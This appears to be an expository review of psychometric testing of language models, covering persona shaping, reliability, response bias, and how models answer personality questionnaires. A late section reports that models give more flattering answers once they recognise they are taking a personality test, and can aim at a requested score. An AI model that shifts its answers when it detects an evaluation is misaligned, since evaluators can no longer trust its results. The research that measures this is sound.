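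Most of the tuned models reproduced the human pattern. For example, characters that scored high on extraversion reported more positive emotion, and agreeable ones reported less aggression. Flan-PaLM 540B's conscientiousness scores correlated at 0.74 with achievement, 0.73 with conformity and 0.59 with security. In PaLM 62B, a base model, higher openness was associated with lower creativity, the reverse of the human relation. Tuned models usually matched the human pattern better, but even PaLM 62B's agreeableness scores were related to aggression in the expected way.

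The researchers call these criteria external, but each is another questionnaire that the same model answered in the same role. In Cronbach and Meehl's example of an anxiety test, some of the evidence came from sweating palms and fraternity brothers' ratings, neither of which was a self-report. To meet the criteria here, a model only has to know that a kind person would deny getting into fights.

The standard for success is also questionable. A correlation passed if it was at least as strong as the one researchers had found in people. But a model doesn't match human personality better when its correlations are much stronger than the human ones. Its answers may reflect stereotypes in which every agreeable character is peaceful and every open one is creative, whereas real people are less predictable.

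### Shaping personality by prompt

The researchers next tried to change the scores deliberately. They started from a published list of adjectives that mark the Big Five in people, such as "silent" and "talkative" for extraversion, and expanded it to 104. They then added qualifiers such as "extremely" and "a bit" to describe nine levels of each trait. For extraversion, the prompt at level 1 describes a character as extremely introverted, silent, timid and so on. At level 4 the character is "a bit" introverted and silent, at level 5 neither silent nor talkative, and at level 9 extremely extraverted and talkative. The researchers combined each level of the five traits with 50 biographies to make 2,250 prompts, and each model answered the 300-item questionnaire once for every prompt.

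Setting the level of a trait in the prompt worked very well in the stronger models. For GPT-4o, the rank correlation between the level in the prompt and the score on the questionnaire was between 0.96 and 0.98 for every trait. Its median extraversion score went from 1.02 at level 1 to 4.90 at level 9, almost the whole range from 1 to 5. Scores changed less in weaker models. Llama 2-Chat 7B's median neuroticism score, for example, rose only from 2.97 to 3.50.

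In a harder version, the prompt set all five traits at once, each to its lowest or highest level, which gives 32 combinations. Flan-PaLM 540B's scores at the low and high settings still differed by 2.53 points on average. The researchers described this control as similar to that in the single-trait experiment, but the average gap was nearly a third smaller than the 3.67 points found there. For Flan-PaLM 8B, the gap was only 0.62 points.

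Shaping has practical uses. A company that wants a calm, agreeable assistant can check whether a prompt moves the scores in the intended direction. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) applies such prompts to test whether they also change how well and how safely a model performs. The researchers worry about misuse, since a chatbot that adapts its personality to the user may be more persuasive.

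Shaping is weaker evidence that the questionnaire measures a trait of the model. It shows that the scores are related to the trait words, but a prompt that calls a character extremely talkative almost gives the answer to an item about being talkative.

*The Personality Trap* (2026) had models write personas from the answers to one personality questionnaire, the EPQR-A, and found that the descriptions closely mirrored some of the questionnaire's items. When these personas also completed the BFI, extraversion scores on the two tests correlated above 0.94, and neuroticism scores above 0.91 in three of the models. A persona description that contains much of the test can therefore produce correlations that would be remarkable in people.

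### The social media posts

Serapio-García and colleagues saw a weakness in validating questionnaires with other questionnaires. Two measures may agree because they share a format, even if they assess different constructs. Psychologists call this common method bias. The other questionnaires also hadn't been validated for language models, so the researchers looked for a measure that didn't involve rating statements.

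The researchers reused the 2,250 shaping prompts but replaced the questionnaire item with a request for Facebook status updates on topics such as work, family and romantic life. Flan-PaLM 540B wrote 100 updates per prompt, 225,000 in total. A program called Apply Magic Sauce then estimated the Big Five personality traits from the text. Its developers had trained it on people's social media posts. This training data had never been public, so the language models could not have learned from it.

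In the 2023 version of the study, the model's questionnaire scores correlated with the scores from its posts at an average of 0.55 across the five traits, compared with 0.38 for people in an earlier study. The researchers concluded that the questionnaire predicts how personality appears in behaviour, and does so better for models than for people. The rank correlations between the posts and the trait level set in the prompt were 0.74 for extraversion, 0.77 for agreeableness, 0.68 for conscientiousness, 0.72 for neuroticism and 0.47 for openness.

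This was a serious attempt to answer the criticism, and it could have failed. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025), Serapio-García points out that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable on a questionnaire and still behave aggressively in a real task with the same prompts. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) suggests that such mismatches do happen. It compared questionnaire answers with a related measure, the probabilities that models assign when they generate text. Demographic personas shifted the questionnaire answers in the directions one would expect for those groups, but the same personas shifted the generation probabilities in no coherent direction.

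### One prompt behind both measures

But the same prompt shaped both the answers and the posts. Suppose a director tells an actor to play someone extremely shy. The actor fills in a personality test in character and then improvises the character's diary. A reader of the diary will probably judge its writer to be shy. If the actor does this for many different roles, the test scores will correlate with the readers' judgments. We can tell from this correlation that the actor plays each role consistently, but not whether the actor is shy.

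The instructions for the posts tightened the connection further by telling the model to write as the person described and to make each update reflect "the person's character and description". Some of the researchers' examples reuse a lot of the prompt, although they had expected status updates to discourage this. One biography describes a 32-year-old who lives with their parents, plays video games all day and eats takeaway food, and the resulting post mentions all of this. A character described as socially conservative complains about liberals. Another, prompted to be high in openness, calls itself adventurous and spontaneous, and "spontaneous" is one of the adjectives for high openness.

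If the questionnaire and the posts have only the prompt in common, the correlation between them should be roughly the product of their correlations with the prompt. For Flan-PaLM 540B's extraversion, the prompted level correlated at 0.97 with the questionnaire and at 0.74 with the posts, so the expected correlation is 0.97 × 0.74 = 0.72. The same calculation gives 0.45 for openness and an average of 0.65 over the five traits.

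The observed average of 0.55 is no higher than this. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 0.55 covers all 2,250 prompts for every trait, while each prompted-level correlation covers only the 450 prompts that targeted that trait. Even so, a shared prompt seems enough to explain a correlation of this size, without any further disposition in the model. To show that the questionnaire adds information beyond the prompt, one would have to hold the prompt's trait level fixed and find that questionnaire scores still predict differences in the posts.

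The comparison with people has a separate problem. The prompts spread characters evenly from one extreme of a trait to the other, whereas most people are nearer the middle. A wider spread makes a correlation larger. Suppose the questionnaire predicts posts exactly as it does in people, with a correlation of 0.38. If the spread of trait levels doubles and the error stays the same, the correlation rises to about 0.63. The higher figure for Flan-PaLM 540B is therefore not evidence that questionnaires work better for models than for people.

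The posts show that a personality description that changes a strong model's questionnaire answers also changes its free writing, enough for an independent program to detect. A questionnaire may therefore be an easy way for a developer to check whether a persona prompt is working. But the developer already knows what the prompt says, and for Flan-PaLM 540B the prompted level itself predicted the posts well.

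An auditor usually wants to know how a chatbot will behave when nobody has told it to adopt an extreme personality, and the study offers little evidence on that. Questionnaires may be an especially poor way to find out, because models' answers to them are unusually sensitive to personas. *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026) cites earlier findings that personas have only a limited effect on how models label other people's texts, but explain a sizeable share of the variation in models' answers about themselves.

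Later researchers have sometimes drawn stronger conclusions from the study than it supports. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* cites it as showing that models have "stable and interpretable personality profiles". The profiles are stable when the introductory phrase or the answer format changes, but in the shaping experiment a few adjectives could easily move them from one end of the scale to the other. Ye and colleagues more accurately contrast this highly steerable "synthetic personality" with stable human dispositions. A direct test of a model's own disposition would measure it without a persona and then examine the model's behaviour in tasks whose prompts don't mention personality, as some later studies have tried to do.

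## Who is the test-taker: the model, a persona or a single run

Serapio-García and colleagues report an alpha of 0.97 for Flan-PaLM 540B's agreeableness. The figure is based on differences among 1,250 profiles that a single model played, so it can't be used to determine whether Flan-PaLM is more agreeable than GPT-4o. Reliability and factor analysis both depend on differences within a group. In human testing the group is made up of people, but with language models the researcher has to choose whether it is made up of models, personas or single runs.

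Philosophers face a similar choice when they ask where a mind in such a system would be, if there is one. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses the model itself, the hardware that runs it, the model as it runs in one conversation, the whole conversation (even if several models contribute to it) and the persona. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes Beckmann and Butlin's combined option, which groups all the stretches in which the same model has the same persona. Psychometricians can leave the question of minds open, but they have to say whose score they are reporting.

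### Three ways to make up a group

| Members of the group | Question the scores can answer |
|---|---|
| Many personas played by one model | Does the test distinguish the characters this model plays? |
| Many models, each counted once | Does the test distinguish models? |
| Many runs of one model | How stable is this model's score? |

A social scientist who wants simulated survey respondents can treat a group of personas as the test-taker and ask, for example, whether their answers vary as much as real people's. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), 37 models played respondents to two workplace questionnaires. For the median model, the standard deviation of answers to an item was about half the human figure (0.55 times as large on one questionnaire and 0.47 on the other).

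An auditor who wants to compare chatbots needs a group of models. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) covers 17 models of different sizes and families. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) treat each of 56 models as one respondent in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*.

Repeated runs of one model show how much its score depends on chance. They contain no information about differences between models, so a factor analysis of them would only show which answers vary together from run to run. Counting each run as a separate test-taker also inflates the sample. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) avoids this by weighting the runs. It has 30 runs from each of 25 models and uses 15 per model in each half of the analysis. Each half has 375 rows, but each row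 has a weight of 1/15, so the effective sample is still 25.

A high reliability coefficient can show that ratings distinguish the things being rated without showing that they distinguish the models that gave them. In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026), 34 models rated the same 12 profiles of people in three separate runs. The average retest reliability was high (0.965) because the profiles differ a lot from one another and each model rated them much the same way every time. The models also agreed almost perfectly on how to order the profiles (a coefficient of 0.948, where 1 is complete agreement), so the order hardly distinguishes one model from another.

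### One set of scores, two reliabilities

We can make this precise by writing a trait score as a sum of effects:

score = overall mean + model effect + persona effect + wording effect + residual

The model effect is how far a model's average score across characters lies above or below the overall average. The persona effect is the same difference for a character, averaged across models, and the wording effect is the same difference for a version of the prompt. The residual is everything else, including the randomness of sampling. If the effects and the residual are independent, their variances add up to the total variance of the scores.

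Researchers can estimate these variance components with generalizability theory, an extension of classical test theory. They then decide, based on the purpose of the study, which component is the object of measurement and which are sources of error. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), for instance, uses models as raters, so differences between models are part of the error.

Here is an invented example. Several models play the same set of personas and complete an extraversion questionnaire, always with the same wording. The variances are 0.02 for models, 0.80 for personas and 0.10 for the residual. For ranking the personas that one model plays, the reliability is

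0.80 / (0.80 + 0.10) = 0.89

For ranking models that all play the same persona, it is

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.10) = 0.17

Both figures are correct and come from the same data, but the 0.89 describes the personas. If a paper reported only that figure, a reader who took it as a property of the models would be badly misled.

If the residual is entirely run-to-run noise, averaging 45 runs per model reduces its variance from 0.10 to about 0.002 and raises the reliability for models to 0.90. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that language models recommend, uses the same kind of arithmetic to decide whether an audit needs more runs, more models or both.

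Running the same prompt more times does not reduce the error that comes from its wording. Suppose that half of the model variance in the example (0.01 of the 0.02) is an interaction between model and wording, meaning that some models score higher than others only with this prompt. An auditor who uses a single wording cannot separate this interaction from the model effect, but has to count it as error if the ranking should hold for other wordings. The reliability for one run is then 0.01/0.12 = 0.08, and even an unlimited number of runs cannot raise it above 0.50. The remedy is to test every model with several wordings.

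The persona component can be smaller than in the example. *Measure what Matters* (2025) breaks down the variance in situational judgment tests, in which the test-taker chooses how to respond to a described situation. The situation accounted for about 39 per cent and the persona for only 3.75 per cent. The other 57 per cent was residual, some of which may come from personas reacting differently to particular situations.

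In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), GPT-5-mini answered survey questions as many different people. The attributes in the persona descriptions left unexplained variance equal to 0.147 times the variance of human answers. Most of this remainder can't be treated as the individuality of the simulated people, because when the model answered repeatedly as the same person, the variance between runs was 0.098 on the same scale, about two thirds of the remainder.

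### How much individuality do models have?

Models differ in style. *Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) describes an earlier study that trained a classifier to identify which model had written a text. The classifier was 97 per cent accurate, but it relied mainly on characteristic phrases and formatting. Kriegmair and Wulff wanted to know whether models also differ in how they evaluate particular things, after accounting for general answering habits and random noise.

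Ten open-weight models (ones whose parameters anyone can download) rated 107,083 words on 14 scales from psycholinguistics, including how concrete, how exciting, how funny, and how masculine or feminine a word is. Each model rated each word five times per scale at a temperature of 1, which gave about 74.9 million valid ratings.

The researchers analysed each scale with a crossed random-effects model. "Crossed" means that every language model rates every word, and "random effects" means that the analysis estimates a variance for each source of difference. It splits a rating into five parts:

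rating = overall mean + word effect + model bias + model-by-word effect + noise

The word effect is the consensus among the models about a word. The model bias is a tendency to give higher or lower ratings to all words. The model-by-word effect, which the researchers call idiosyncrasy, is what remains of a model's typical rating of a word after subtracting the other effects. Suppose the models on average rate "storm" at 4.8 on the scale from feminine (1) to masculine (7), and one model rates all words 0.3 higher than average. We would expect this model to rate "storm" at 5.1. If its ratings of the word average 6.0 over many repetitions, the idiosyncrasy is 0.9. With only one rating per word from each model, we could not tell idiosyncrasy from noise.

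On average, idiosyncrasy made up 16.9 per cent of the variance, consensus 32.1 per cent, and model bias and noise together the remaining 51 per cent. The share of idiosyncrasy ranged from 4.8 per cent, for how positive or negative a word is, to 34.0 per cent, for its association with gender.

To check that their analysis wasn't producing idiosyncrasy by accident, Kriegmair and Wulff simulated data without any, 100 times for each scale, and analysed it in the same way. The spurious share stayed below 0.033 per cent. They also predicted each model's idiosyncrasies on one scale from idiosyncrasies on the other 13. A model's own idiosyncrasies explained 1.7 to 3.4 times as much variance as those of other models, so they are connected across scales in a pattern specific to each model.

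This is good evidence of stable differences between models, but the 16.9 per cent is a share of the variance in single ratings and applies only to these words, models and temperature. A higher temperature would add noise and lower the share without changing any model's typical ratings.

The 16.9 per cent is also not a measure of personality in the usual sense. A questionnaire score adds up many items, and idiosyncrasies largely cancel out in the total because they are deviations in both directions from a model's own average. A model that rated every word as more exciting than other models did would have a high bias, not a high idiosyncrasy. The study therefore supports the claim that models react differently to particular words, but provides no evidence for broad traits like extraversion.

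In people, as in the models, much of the individuality lies in reactions to particular items. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) analysed a survey in which the same people answered the same questions twice. After removing the average answer to each question, it attributed 6.4 per cent of the remaining variance to people's general tendency to answer higher or lower, 54.8 per cent to stable reactions to particular questions, and 38.8 per cent to noise. If we remove the consensus from the models' ratings in the same way, idiosyncrasy makes up about a quarter of the remaining variance (16.9/67.9), though the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

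Kriegmair and Wulff used one prompt per scale, so some of the idiosyncrasy may come from the prompt's wording. They also list as open questions whether the differences persist when the words appear in context and whether those differences predict how models behave.

### Are scores stable?

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends retesting a model with independent runs that use the same prompt and settings. Retesting is still needed at a temperature of 0. In principle every run should give the same answer at that setting, but small rounding differences in the hardware can change the output, and a company may update a model without announcing it.

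Studies of stability have reached opposite conclusions. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) concluded that GPT-3.5 Turbo's reliability was satisfactory. They gave it the BFI under 2,500 conditions, combining five sets of instructions, five versions of the items, ten languages, five ways of labelling the options and two option orders. The standard deviations of the five trait scores were between 0.3 and 0.4 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 between people. About 3 per cent of the results were outliers, nearly all from Arabic or Chinese prompts with numbered options in descending order. Tests every two weeks from September 2023 to January 2024 found no significant change, although OpenAI updated the model during that time.

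Tosato, Helbling and colleagues concluded in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (AAAI 2026) that instability persists even in the largest models. They collected more than two million answers from over two dozen models, using the BFI and a questionnaire on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. They measured instability mainly by the standard deviation of a model's answers to the same question across repeated runs, usually 250.

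- **Model size.** Larger models varied less, but the standard deviation was still above 0.3 for models with more than 400 billion parameters. The larger models also had more extreme trait scores, and answers near the end of a scale have less room to vary.
- **Question order.** Shuffling the questions was enough to change the answers even at a temperature of 0. This can happen only if the questions share a conversation.
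- **Conversation history.** Keeping earlier questions and answers in the conversation made the 19 models below 50 billion parameters less consistent across runs and the four larger ones more consistent.
- **Reasoning.** Models that reasoned before answering varied more from run to run. In most of the families where the researchers could check, they also assigned a higher probability to the answer they gave. The researchers' explanation is that a model writes a different justification each time and then gives the answer that fits it.

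Huang and colleagues treat a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.4 as a sign of reliability, while Tosato and colleagues treat one just above 0.3 as a sign of instability. The larger models in the second study may even be more stable than the models in the first, because the second study's figure is for single questions and the first study's is for trait scores, which average several questions. If the nine agreeableness items varied independently, a standard deviation of 0.3 per item would shrink to 0.1 for the score. Shuffling may shift several answers in the same direction, so the score's standard deviation is probably between 0.1 and 0.3.

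Neither standard shows whether the test can distinguish models. A model that answered 3 to every item would be perfectly stable. Huang and colleagues compared the variation within one model to the variation between people, but reliability for models depends on the variation between models. Suppose models' average scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, and each model's score has a standard deviation of 0.35 across conditions. If each model were tested under a single condition chosen at random for that model, the test's reliability would be 0.04/(0.04 + 0.1225) = 0.25. For comparison, *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) cites retest reliabilities of 0.76 to 0.84 over eight weeks for people who took a newer version of the BFI.

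A direct comparison with people is less favourable to models. *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) retested both and found significantly more variation in the models' scores, which also depended more on outside input. On balance, the instability seems real, but Tosato and colleagues go too far in suggesting that current models lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behaviour, since variable answers to a questionnaire could have many causes.

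The findings on conversation history also matter for choosing the test-taker, because if a model's first few answers influence the rest, it may answer consistently within a conversation but differently across conversations. Comparing the variance within conversations to the variance between them would show whether agreement among the items is a property of the model or only of the conversation.

### The undefined population of models

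A study of differences between models needs a sample drawn from a population of models. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, points out that such a sample is hard to obtain and that the population is even harder to define. The population could be every model ever released, every model now in use, or every model that someone could build. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adds that companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests.

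Many models share ancestors, which Sühr and colleagues raised as a problem for sampling. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) lists 143 models in the Qwen 2.5-7B family alone, many of which developers made by training an existing model further or by merging several. Related models also tend to produce similar output. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) matched each model to the one with the most similar distribution of single-token answers, which identified its family 59.5 per cent of the time, compared with 18.4 per cent by chance. *LLM DNA* (2025) uses models' behaviour to reconstruct a family tree that generally agrees with their actual history.

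Related models provide less information than the same number of independent ones. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) has 41 models in its main sample, but they come from only five families, or about eight per family. If scores within a family correlated at 0.5, the 41 models would provide about as much information for estimating an average as 9 independent ones (41/(1 + 7.2 × 0.5) ≈ 9). Removing near-duplicates helps, but researchers must decide how similar two models have to be to count as duplicates. Kearns describes a study that reduced a leaderboard of 3,862 models to 591 this way, partly by subjective criteria.

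Small samples are a particular problem for factor analysis. A 300-item questionnaire has 44,850 correlations between pairs of items, far too many to estimate well from 50 or 60 models. Even large leaderboards have more questions than models, so Federiakin analysed average scores on six benchmarks instead of answers to individual questions. The analysis also assumes that the same factor loadings hold for every model. Federiakin considers it entirely plausible that they don't, since models differ in architecture and training data.

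Collecting more answers from each model doesn't solve this. Kriegmair and Wulff had 74.9 million ratings but only ten models, including two from Alibaba and two from OpenAI. Even if the ten were independent, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the variance of model bias would run from about half the estimate to more than three times it. Adding 20 near-copies of one Qwen model would probably have lowered the share of idiosyncrasy, because near-copies would tend to deviate from the consensus in the same way.

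Some comparisons don't need a population. A hospital choosing between two chatbots can test both with many runs and several wordings, and check whether the difference between them is larger than the variation within each. A regulator interested in the ten most widely used chatbots can test all ten. Researchers who want to find the dimensions along which language models in general differ do need a population, and they have not yet agreed on one.

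## Response bias and test recognition

Suppose one model answers "4" to every item on a five-point questionnaire, a second always answers "2" and a third always answers "5". Each model's score will be the same on every retest. If all the items are forward-keyed, they will also correlate perfectly across the three models, and Cronbach's alpha will be 1, even though none of the answers depended on the content of the items.

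Meyer and colleagues tested 56 models and found five that each answered all 300 items of a Big Five questionnaire with a single number. They wanted to know how far a milder form of the same tendency explains the differences among models in general.

### Separating the trait from the bias

They describe the answer to an item as

answer = *m* + *k*(*θ* − *m*) + *b* + error

Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale, *θ* is the test-taker's trait level and *b* is the response bias. The keying *k* is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one, so the trait moves answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while the bias moves both in the same direction.

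Let *F* be the mean answer to the forward-keyed items and *R* the mean answer to the reverse-keyed items, before any rescoring. With enough items the errors roughly average out, which leaves

*F* = *θ* + *b*

*R* = 2*m* − *θ* + *b*

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

*θ* = *m* + (*F* − *R*)/2

*b* = (*F* + *R*)/2 − *m*

Take two test-takers who complete an extraversion questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 5, so that *m* is 3.

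| | Forward mean | Reverse mean | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test-taker | 4.2 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Second test-taker | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The first test-taker agrees with "Am the life of the party" and rejects "Don't talk a lot". The second tends to agree with both statements, and is close to average once we remove the bias. How extraverted the second test-taker looks therefore depends on which items we choose. A questionnaire with only forward-keyed items would give both test-takers a score of 4.2, while one with only reverse-keyed items would give the second a score of 2.2 after rescoring (6 − 3.8), which looks introverted.

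The same reasoning gives a test for a whole group. If its members differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward means will have low reverse means, so the correlation *r* between the two means will be negative. If they differ mainly in bias, *r* will be positive. When the errors are small, bias accounts for a share (1 + *r*)/2 of the variance that trait and bias produce together.

### Differences between models are mostly bias

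Meyer and colleagues tested 46 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and ten proprietary ones, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini. All were instruction-tuned. They gave the models each item of the IPIP-NEO in a fresh conversation, without a persona, and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. Between 40 and 60 per cent of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed.

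For neuroticism, the correlation between forward and reverse means was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models. The bias share is therefore 9 per cent for people and 84 per cent for models. Across the five traits, the share ranged from 9 to 16 per cent for people and from 81 to 90 per cent for models. Leaving out the five models that always gave the same answer lowers the models' range only to about 78 to 87 per cent.

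These percentages describe differences between models, not the answers of any one model. The models' estimated trait levels were close together, near the midpoint of the scale. If every model were equally agreeable, even a small bias would account for all the differences in their agreeableness scores. So the result is a strong reason not to rank models by their questionnaire scores, but it does not show whether the models share some disposition.

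Larger open-weight models were only slightly less biased, and the relation with size was not statistically significant for any trait. The proprietary models did better. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Meyer and colleagues also compare the models with the average of all the people, and by this standard even the proprietary models are consistently more biased. They prefer this comparison because it removes noise. But averaging thousands of people also cancels out their opposing biases towards agreement and disagreement, while each model keeps its own bias, so the comparison with the median person seems fairer. Ten models are too few for firm conclusions, and the researchers tested them in April and May 2026, so newer models may be less biased.

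Forcing a model to answer may be one source of the bias. The researchers restricted the open-weight models to the permitted options. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026), nine models could leave items without a valid answer, and did so 17 per cent of the time in English and 9 per cent in Chinese. The rate was above 20 per cent for extraversion and emotional stability, but below 4 per cent for dominance and moral disengagement (excusing one's own wrongdoing). If a model has no basis for an answer but must give one, a habitual preference for one end of the scale could easily determine its choice. Extraversion also had the largest bias share in the study of 56 models. This is suggestive, but nobody has yet tested the explanation directly.

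### How bias becomes reliability

A shared response bias can raise or lower Cronbach's alpha, depending on how the items are keyed. If a group of models answers ten items from bias alone, and the raw answers to any two items correlate at 0.6, alpha is 6/6.4 = 0.94 when all ten items are forward-keyed. If five are reverse-keyed and the models answer the same way, rescoring those five changes the sign of the correlation for the 25 pairs with opposite keying, while the other 20 pairs stay at 0.6. The mean correlation becomes (20 × 0.6 − 25 × 0.6)/45 = −0.07, and alpha falls to about −1.7.

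To see whether real tests follow this pattern, Meyer and colleagues added 24 measures of risk-taking that 1,507 people had completed for an earlier study. With the five personality traits, this made 29 instruments, counting each subscale separately. Some had no reverse-keyed items and others were half reverse-keyed. Among models, instruments with a larger share of reverse-keyed items had a lower mean correlation between items (r = −0.95). When nearly all the items were keyed in the same direction, alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which most researchers would call good or excellent. When the keying was balanced, the items were nearly unrelated and alpha was negative.

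The corresponding figure for people was −0.41. Their answers to different items were also somewhat less consistent on balanced instruments but remained clearly related, as one would expect if their answers depend mainly on the trait being measured.

Many of the 29 instruments are subscales of the same few questionnaires, so they provide less evidence than 29 independent tests would. But the pattern held in all ten conditions the researchers tried, with correlations from −0.83 to −0.95. They varied whether the model saw earlier items, how they extracted the answer and whether the response options ran in the usual order. To check whether models were simply misreading negations such as "don't", they excluded reverse-keyed items with a negation from the personality questionnaire, which made almost no difference.

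Behavioural tasks, which researchers who distrust questionnaires often use instead, can have the same flaw. In a typical risk task, the test-taker chooses between gamble A and gamble B. Someone who likes risk will choose the riskier gamble, whichever label it has. A model that favours the label "B" will choose B every time, so it will look bold or cautious depending on whether B is usually the riskier gamble. The study's lowest reported alpha, −0.52, came from a behavioural task.

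Meyer and colleagues conclude that behavioural tasks are also prone to response bias. The warning is reasonable, but the evidence is weaker than for questionnaires. Only three of the 29 instruments are behavioural tasks. In one of them, the position of the risky gamble depends on whether the choice involves gains or losses, so a model that really took more risks with losses than with gains would also appear biased.

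The researchers list other limits. They tested only instruction-tuned models, mostly at a temperature of zero, and only on personality and risk. Their equation leaves out other response biases, such as a preference for extreme answers or the midpoint. They also treated each model as one respondent in its default state, without a persona.

The last limit matters when comparing their results with those of Serapio-García and colleagues, who used the same 300 items. Those items are nearly balanced, so a pure response bias would have produced alphas near or below zero, not the 0.97 that Flan-PaLM 540B reached for agreeableness. The content of the items must have affected those answers, presumably because the persona descriptions gave the model a basis for answering. The two studies are therefore compatible. A capable model can distinguish an agreeable character from a hostile one, even though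 the differences between models without personas are mostly bias.

### Agreement, option order and wording

In people, the best-known bias of this kind is acquiescence, a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. Meyer and colleagues found that some models lean towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end. General acquiescence would push them all the same way, so it doesn't seem to explain the models' bias, even though developers train chatbots to be accommodating.

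Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested directly for acquiescence by having five models classify passages from legal documents using differently worded questions. The neutral wording might ask whether a clause was valid or void, while others asked "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" In English, all five models rejected the suggested answer more often when asked whether they agreed with it than under the neutral wording. German and Polish showed no consistent pattern.

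Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no" regardless of its meaning, because most of them also said "no" fairly often when asked whether they disagreed. The counts look more like a tendency to reject the suggested answer, though neither pattern is human acquiescence. GPT-4o chose the first option, such as "valid", 2,129 times under the neutral wording. To be consistent, it should have said "no" just as often when asked whether it disagreed with that option, but it did so only 1,476 times. Counted this way, all five models moved away from the first option, both when asked whether they agreed with it and when asked whether they disagreed.

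A model may also prefer options in a particular position in the list. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the response scale of survey questions changed the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The pattern suggests a preference for later options, although the model was small. In a similar test described in *R.U.Psycho?* (2025), reversing the options of a depression questionnaire moved GPT-4o mini and a Llama model into less severe categories of depression, while a Qwen model's scores rose slightly. A correction that works for one model could therefore make another's score less accurate.

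Asking each question with the answer options in both orders and averaging the answers cancels a simple preference for the last option, because that option means agreement in one order and disagreement in the other. It doesn't cancel a tendency to agree or disagree. Reversing the scale for every item without averaging doesn't cancel even the preference for the last option, which still shifts the answers to all items in the same direction.

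The evidence on wording is more mixed. *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023) reports that three prompts with the same meaning produced significantly different scores for the same model. Huang and colleagues included all three prompts among their 2,500 conditions and still judged GPT-3.5 Turbo reliable. In one analysis, they compared the average score under each wording with the average under all the others, and did the same for each language, label format and option order. Only 7 of 135 comparisons differed by more than 0.15 points. But averages over hundreds of conditions can hide large changes in particular combinations, and most researchers use a single prompt.

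Question order affects some models more than others. In *CAPE* (2025), the profiles of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo stayed stable when the order changed. Those of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B shifted considerably, especially when all the questions about one trait were grouped together. Grouping makes it easier for earlier answers to influence later ones, and it may also make it more obvious what the questions are about.

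### Recognising a personality test

People who take a personality test often give answers that make them look good, which psychologists call socially desirable responding. For the Big Five, this usually means lower scores on neuroticism and higher scores on the other four traits. This bias depends on the content of the items, unlike a preference for high numbers.

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a 100-item questionnaire in batches of different sizes, each in a new conversation. GPT-4's scores became much more flattering as the batches grew.

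| Trait | One item per prompt | 20 items per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 |

The average change was 1.2 standard deviations of human scores. All the models shifted in the same direction, though some shifted much less (0.18 standard deviations for Llama 2 between one and ten items per prompt).

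The researchers attribute the shift to models inferring from several items that they are taking a personality test. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified their source as a personality survey more than 90 per cent of the time. Even with only one item in the prompt, telling GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five test had about the same effect as showing it five. The shift therefore can't be explained entirely by the larger number of earlier answers that a model might copy in a larger batch. However, models that recognise the survey more often don't always shift more. GPT-3.5 recognised it less often than PaLM 2 (45 against 55 per cent) but shifted more.

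These models are now old, but later ones are at least as good at recognising what a test measures. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, examined 21 models on four questionnaires. The models matched items to the right trait or value almost perfectly, with an average F1 score of 0.94 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). When told to answer in a way that would get a particular score, GPT-5 missed it by only 0.10 points on average. Random answers on a five-point scale would miss by 1.73.

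The researchers take this as evidence of contamination, meaning the tests were in the training data. That is probably true of well-known questionnaires, and GPT-5 could fill in the missing keyword of an item 79 per cent of the time. But a model doesn't need to have seen an item to know that "has a forgiving nature" concerns agreeableness. On average, when the models tried to recall an item from its number, their answers were no closer to the real wording than a general definition of the trait was. Much of the result may therefore reflect reading comprehension, in which case keeping a questionnaire secret would not prevent it.

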